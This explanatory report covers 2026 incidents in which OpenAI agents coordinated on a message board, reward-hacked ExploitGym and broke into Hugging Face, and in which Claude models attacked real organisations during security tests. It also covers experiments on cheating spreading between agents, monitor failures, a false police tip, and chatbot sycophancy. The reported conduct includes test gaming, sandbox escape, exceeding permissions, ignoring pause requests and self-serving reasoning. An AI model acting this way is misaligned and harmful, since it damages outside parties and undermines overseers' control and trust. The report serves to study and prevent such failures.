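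OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour separately. Words such as "believed" and "wanted" below refer to what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning, not to feelings.

### From a missing file to a break-in

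On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file of protein data that it couldn't reach. It asked for the file in a note that it left on an internal server, which supplied software to many sandboxes. Other agents soon found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but they decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.

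Testing resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. One agent concluded that its task was impossible because the assigned flaw couldn't produce the flag, and it asked for help on the rebuilt server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board by 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

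Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access and announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the tests. Agents then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, which set off the alert that led to their discovery.

### How training rewarded cheating

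OpenAI found that the models had learned reward hacking during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too.

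Cheating can spread quickly through training. Suppose developers let a model make 1,000 attempts at some tasks, keep the attempts that pass, and train the model to imitate them. The model cheats in 10 attempts, and all 10 pass. The other 990 attempts are honest, and 10% of them pass, which adds 99. Cheats therefore rise from 1% of the attempts to 9% of the examples the model learns from. If the model then cheats 9% of the time, cheats will make up half of the passing attempts in the next round and 91% in the one after that. If the tasks are impossible, every passing attempt is a cheat, so the model learns only from cheats.

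Real training is more complicated, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. But when it reviewed the records of one training run behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reports that METR found it trying to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities.

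Unlike the Twitter agent's drift towards toxic posts, a habit learned in training carries over to every new copy of the model.

### No reward for stopping

The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

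ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so models may have cheated on some of the impossible tasks and been credited with solving them.

Scoring that rewards only success helps explain the persistence. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. An agent that stops gets 0, so any method with some chance q of passing is at least as good, however dubious it is. If the agent also receives credit s for reporting that a task is broken, stopping becomes the better choice when

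s > q

OpenAI is now adding this kind of credit in training. Choosing its size is difficult, because it can also reward giving up on tasks that are merely hard. If s were 0.2 and nobody checked the reports, an agent would score higher by abandoning every task it had less than a 20% chance of solving. Checking the reports requires developers to know which tasks are broken, and they didn't know that for many of these tasks.

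Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI treats this as a sign that persistence makes bad behaviour worse. That seems plausible, but those agents also had more time to find the board.

### Messages and borrowed goals

OpenAI thinks the improvised communication came from training its models to divide work among several agents through an approved tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and replied. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during the training run it examined, but that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

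Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This resembles prompt injection, since the agent treated text it had read as an instruction, but the text came from another test agent with no more authority than the first.

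By working together, the agents did more than any of them could have done alone. They divided the work, set up personal mailboxes and assigned jobs. One agent, which had taken over the notes of the agent that started the board, sent hundreds of assignments. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

### A check that didn't exist

Within hours of the first message on the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got the flag. But the agents had read the public paper about ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent found the flag through the intended flaw. Their instructions also said that other methods would fail, so they concluded that the flag wasn't enough.

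This mistake was reasonable, and it kept the agents working for days. They wanted to know how the scorer worked, and some thought that records of other test runs stored at Hugging Face might show them. METR had an AI system sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Most had several, including these:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
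| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to review these labels carefully. However, OpenAI agrees that the imagined check led many agents to keep working after they had the right flag, and that the extra work didn't improve their scores.

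Developers therefore can't prevent this behaviour just by making sure that cheating doesn't raise the score. An agent acts on its own prediction of how the scorer works, and it may expect cheating to succeed when it would fail, or the reverse. If OpenAI had told the agents exactly how it would score them, they wouldn't have had this reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would also have learned that they could cheat by submitting the flag.

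### Agents that refused

Some agents declined to join the break-in. One saw the others breaking into Hugging Face and reasoned that this was "clearly unethical," adding, "We won't." Another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. It dropped the plan after a third agent vetoed it. OpenAI also found agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

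Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that more than 90% joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report anything, though they hadn't looked for one.

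The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the others presumably never found the board, so their absence from it isn't much evidence of restraint.

The best evidence that the behaviour can be changed comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident. It measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's customers get a harness and a system prompt (the standing instructions) that encourage the model to stay within bounds. When OpenAI used these instead of its bare research set-up, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary, and they don't show how much the harness and the prompt each contributed, because OpenAI changed both together.

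Even a 100-fold drop may not be enough at this scale, because a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and it took only one to start the message board. But seven agents would have influenced the rest far less, so the total could have fallen by more than 100-fold.

### How cheating spreads

We can't tell from the incident how much the agents influenced one another, because they had the same training and many had the same kind of impossible task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

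When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% exaggerates the influence of teammates. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and adding this sentence made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. A fairer comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

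| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat still made a very large difference. Vaid's results suggest that it both worked as permission and showed the agent how to pass. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. A system that catches a cheat should probably also remove it from the record that other agents read.

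The effect mostly disappeared once agents no longer had the text that caused it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% against 32%. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The experiments didn't change the models' weights, so clearing an agent's history can undo this kind of influence, but not a habit learned in training.

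Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began to 30% three rounds later. The share rose to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Something similar may have happened on the OpenAI agents' message board, where a veto stopped an email before any agent sent it, but objections did little once hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face.

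Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which shows that agents don't have to be this easily influenced. In another study that Vaid cites, however, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on how the models are tested. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary work.

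### An outlier or a pattern?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. METR and Redwood don't dispute those factors but describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, while METR and Redwood think most agents wanted to understand the scorer and doubted that their tasks had solutions.

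Their report also pays more attention to the agents' loyalty to the group. Some risked their tasks to run experiments that could only help others. One agent with a large budget left considered that ending its run would forfeit its chance of success, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it to go ahead.

Neither account is complete. OpenAI could examine the training records but was investigating its own mistakes. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

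In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly mundane, and points out that the company's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning.

Later reports have weakened the case that the Hugging Face break-in was an outlier. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, through a very similar sequence of events. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents by late September. Anthropic has also reported that Claude acted on real systems during tests.

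OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the July attack and announced stronger controls in August. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task got out of its sandbox and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The September escape was much less serious than the July attack, and Kahn's account mentions only one agent. This suggests that an agent can break out of a sandbox without a message board or a swarm, though the size and coordination of the July attack may still have been unusual. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

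### Does skill at long tasks come with wanting?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that an AI system can't become good at long, difficult tasks without also acting as though it wants things. His argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody predicted.
2. An agent that wanders off towards something else at each obstacle won't finish. To succeed reliably, it has to keep finding new routes to the same result.
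3. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In this sense a chess program wants checkmate, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.
4. So as AI systems get better at long tasks, they will behave more as if they want things.

He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the agent's goal may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they later invented birth control. An agent could likewise acquire a mixture of aims that happened to go with high scores in training. If people then tried to switch it off, it would treat them as another obstacle to get around.

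The argument relates to the idea of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Money, information, access to computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any aim, so agents with very different aims might all pursue them.

Much of the incident fits the idea of instrumental goals. The agents got around one barrier after another, and after OpenAI erased their first message board, agents in the next tests built a new one. They collected access and login details they had no immediate use for. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered resources for the group instead, which is an especially clear example.

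Other parts of Soares's account fit less well. He describes an agent that keeps returning to one target, but these agents changed targets easily when others gave them assignments, and some gave up their own chance of passing. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of the remaining agents told the group or waited. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about avoiding detection by humans. This is only weak evidence against Soares's warning about shutdown, since the agents had no contact with the people who might have stopped them.

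Ordinary training flaws offer a simpler explanation, one that doesn't require a general link between skill and wanting. OpenAI gave its models broken tasks, rewarded some cheating, trained them to cooperate and didn't teach them when to stop. If this explanation is right, better training should make the behaviour rarer even as agents improve at long tasks. On Soares's view, a capable agent will tend to find other forms of overreach after one is fixed.

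The 100-fold drop favours the simpler explanation, but only if agents with the production prompt are still as good at long tasks. If the prompt also makes them give up sooner on hard but solvable problems, the drop is what Soares would expect. Claude Opus 5.5's honesty in Vaid's experiments also favours the simpler explanation, although those tasks were short.

The explanations are also partly compatible. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that training on tasks such as coding and hacking gives models goals based on success: finishing the task in front of them, repeating what worked before, and gaining abilities that help them succeed more generally. On this view, the agents tried so hard to pass because they were trained for success, and they tried to do it by cheating because of the training flaws.

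The incident supports Soares's first claim more than his second. The agents worked through many obstacles to get a passing score, but that goal is close to what their training had rewarded, and they showed little sign of a separate long-term aim. OpenAI's new training could provide a better test. If its agents learn to report broken tasks and stay within their permissions, while working just as persistently on tasks they can solve, developers can separate useful persistence from dangerous persistence.

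## Claude's actions on real systems during tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to check its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Staff found a fourth case in August, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers all four.

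The models were doing security exercises built by a testing company called Irregular. As in ExploitGym, they had to retrieve a hidden flag, in this case by attacking a fictional company. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

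| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security firm's database | Time ran out |
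| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms, which install new software to check it. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything.

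### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It explained that the models had been told there was no internet, so they took the real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also put some of the blame on the models. In its September report, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

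It now describes two faults. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Recklessness means carrying on with a task even when this could do harm. They affect different parts of a decision. If p is the probability that a target is real, L the harm from attacking a real one and b the value of solving the exercise, a careful agent attacks only if

b > p × L

Biased reasoning makes p too low, while a reckless agent goes ahead even when p × L is clearly larger than b. Mythos 5 showed signs of both. Researchers paused a copy of its run and asked how likely the target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% and defended its next step.

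### Evidence that the reasoning was biased

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such signs for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it treated the results as simulated, and for the rest it didn't address whether the system was real.

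This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't been told that they were in a simulation. Anyone who has been told that by a trusted source should need more convincing. How much more follows from Bayes' rule, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × …

Here each r is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real, and each sign has an r of 2. Ten independent signs make the odds about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The actual signs weren't fully independent, since a very good replica would produce many of them. But Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before publishing its software and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

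The change in Claude's answers is harder to excuse. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked Claude whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, about 15% did, although nothing had happened to make it more likely that the run was a simulation.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found weak signs of doubts that didn't appear in its written reasoning. The company considers this evidence inconclusive because the tools it used can produce false explanations.

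### Carrying on regardless

To test for recklessness, researchers edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. When they added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to the plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

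A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop at once 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic calls this momentum and found it in all three of the incidents it studied closely. An agent may still be working from instructions it received a thousand actions earlier, whereas a chatbot usually replies shortly after receiving its instructions.

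Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but it always admitted that nobody had given permission when asked who had. Evidence that the company was real didn't change how often it continued. A notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and the remaining cases were mostly harmless reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

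### Models that stopped or tried to

The research model began attacking outsiders after its assigned target shut down automatically. When it later identified a company's name as real, it classed the company as out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better.

The September tests made the model's stopping look more like luck. Researchers replayed the run many times from the moment of recognition, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping, and if its decisions were strongly linked from one action to the next, it might never have stopped.

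When researchers changed the same model's instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 also had such a command. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it recognised that the exercise was impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

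### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic then built imitations of the incidents to compare its models. In one, the only solution to a security exercise was outside the permitted area. In another, the model had ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during programming work |
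|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 behaved worst in every imitation, but Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. In a third imitation, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of these models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

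These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI system steered each scenario to bring out bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way, so the experiment can't show what the same model would do if it thought the situation was real.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that, on real websites, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

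In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the form on the page. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't ban submitting forms.

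Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

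Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviour in the report was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the police tip very well, because nothing was blocking the model, which had a vague task and a form to fill in. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that Anthropic thinks clearer prompts might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents vague tasks every day.

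Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Seven runs among 481 million

Anthropic's July review used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff noticed the omission only while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents, across seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

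The seven cases were among about 481 million transcripts, or one in about 69 million. A person who spent a minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 working years to read them all, and a minute isn't enough for a run with 2,000 actions. A filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand would still raise about 481,000 false alarms for the seven real cases. A random 1% sample would have about a 7% chance of including any of the seven. Before the summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

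Biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in Mythos 5's run when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was doing.

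The large search also didn't turn up the police tip, which Anthropic found almost three weeks after publishing the search results. The search targeted break-ins, so it may have missed the tip because it was too minor, or the transcript may not have been in the collection.

The two rates, one run in 69 million and 82% of runs, differ mostly because the conditions differed. Very few of the 481 million runs combined an open connection, an exercise the model couldn't solve as intended and no stated limits. Harmful actions were common when Anthropic recreated similar conditions. Running the usual tests more often would have helped very little, because Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

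### Real targets and fake ones

A developer can test a chatbot by asking it questions and reading the answers, and a bad answer does no harm during the test. To test an agent, the developer must also give it something to act on and decide how real that should be.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access during the hacking tests in which agents targeted real people and organisations. A human attacker would have that access, and AISI wanted a realistic measure of what the models could do. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a reason for any internet access and is introducing monitors that can block actions while a test is running.

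A fake environment protects outsiders, but a model that recognises it as fake may behave differently. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its blackmail tests of Haiku 4.5, the model that later wrote to the police, because it so often wrote that it was in a test. Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested, so testers can't correct for this by assuming that they do. In the 2025 blackmail test, Opus 4 did more harm when it called the situation real, whereas Mythos 5 did its harm while calling the situation fake.

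Anthropic suspects that training models in simulated environments biases them towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so this assumption is often correct during training. In one task, Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own and used a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It used this kind of excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training runs.

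One of the company's new rules for testers is to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the test and the model can get online, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to explain away what it sees.

### A failure of containment or of the models

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes the first view: "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." There is a good case for this view. A sealed test would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something. It had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The filters it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Claude Code's automated check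 would have been less reliable, denying 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or hid what it had done.

The models also differed greatly in ways that containment doesn't explain. In the same imitation exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%. AISI's tests had a different designer and an internet connection that was open on purpose. Mythos 5 took part in only about a third of those runs but was responsible for nearly all the unauthorised actions.

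Its training partly explains this. Some of Anthropic's early exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting that the task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic released that version, but now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it a wider set of such exercises. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

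The open connection explains how the models reached real organisations, and the differences between models are good evidence that training affected what they did there. Better containment is the quicker fix, but it can't be the only one, because customers use agents to act on real systems. Customers have the safeguards that these tests lacked, but their agents can still face an impossible task or an unclear limit, as Haiku 4.5 did when it had to find something to do on a police website.

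## Long conversations without tools

A chatbot without tools still runs in a loop if its user keeps replying. The user is the environment, and each new message depends on the model's last answer and becomes part of its next input. Agents combine repetition with the power to act, so long chats without tools help separate the effects of the two. Tools can't have caused a problem in such a chat, but repetition may not have caused it either, since some of these problems already appear in a single reply.

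### An update that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

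Reinforcement learning rewards each reply with the sum of several scores, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other training changes together caused the problem by weakening the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main score gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings have weight w, training favours flattery when

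0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

This is true once w exceeds one third. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The GPT‑4o update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as would be expected when the fault is that the model pleases people. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it now says was the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

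This failure could show up as a flattering answer to a user's first message, because the repetition that mattered most was in training. Users rate one reply at a time, and they may enjoy being told to quit their job long before they find out whether the advice was good.

### Safeguards that weaken

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged a problem that does depend on length. Its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

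A long chat gives a model more chances to fail even if its safeguards never weaken, just as an agent that takes more actions is more likely to have a rare accident. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. That is plausible, but OpenAI's statement doesn't include the failure rates from early and late in conversations that would be needed to check it.

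One possible reason is that the user and the model reinforce each other. A model that has agreed a hundred times has a hundred examples of agreement in its input, and the user may become more confident with each one. By Bayes' rule, agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everything should not change the user's confidence. But a user who thinks the chatbot agrees with true claims twice as often as false ones, and who treats each agreement as independent, will go from even odds to near certainty after ten agreements.

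*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates the user's side of these conversations, with users who start from even odds. As the chatbot became more sycophantic, more users became confident of something false, and at the maximum setting this happened in half of the conversations. Half is about what one would expect if the chatbot amplifies whichever way the user first leans. The users reasoned correctly from their assumptions, but those who didn't suspect the chatbot of sycophancy started from a false one. The simulation shows that such a spiral is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

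For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide, and used a language model to label the messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

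Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Length may not be the cause, because people who feel attached to a chatbot also talk to it for longer. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how unusual the 80% figure is.

Later models seem to do better. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules on emotional dependence in 97% of cases, up from 50%, and was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI was still adding safeguards for long chats in May 2026. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting signs of risk that emerge over time.

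### One request in several messages

Long chats can also make ordinary answers worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same information either all at once or in pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

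In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will get three hours, and that wrong answer stays in the text it uses to produce later replies.

The researchers tried 600 requests on 15 models, ten times each. Putting the pieces of a request into one message as a bulleted list gave 95% of the original score, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading them over several messages lowered scores by 39% on average, which would take a model from 90 points to about 55. This happened even though a correct answer at any point in the conversation counted as a success.

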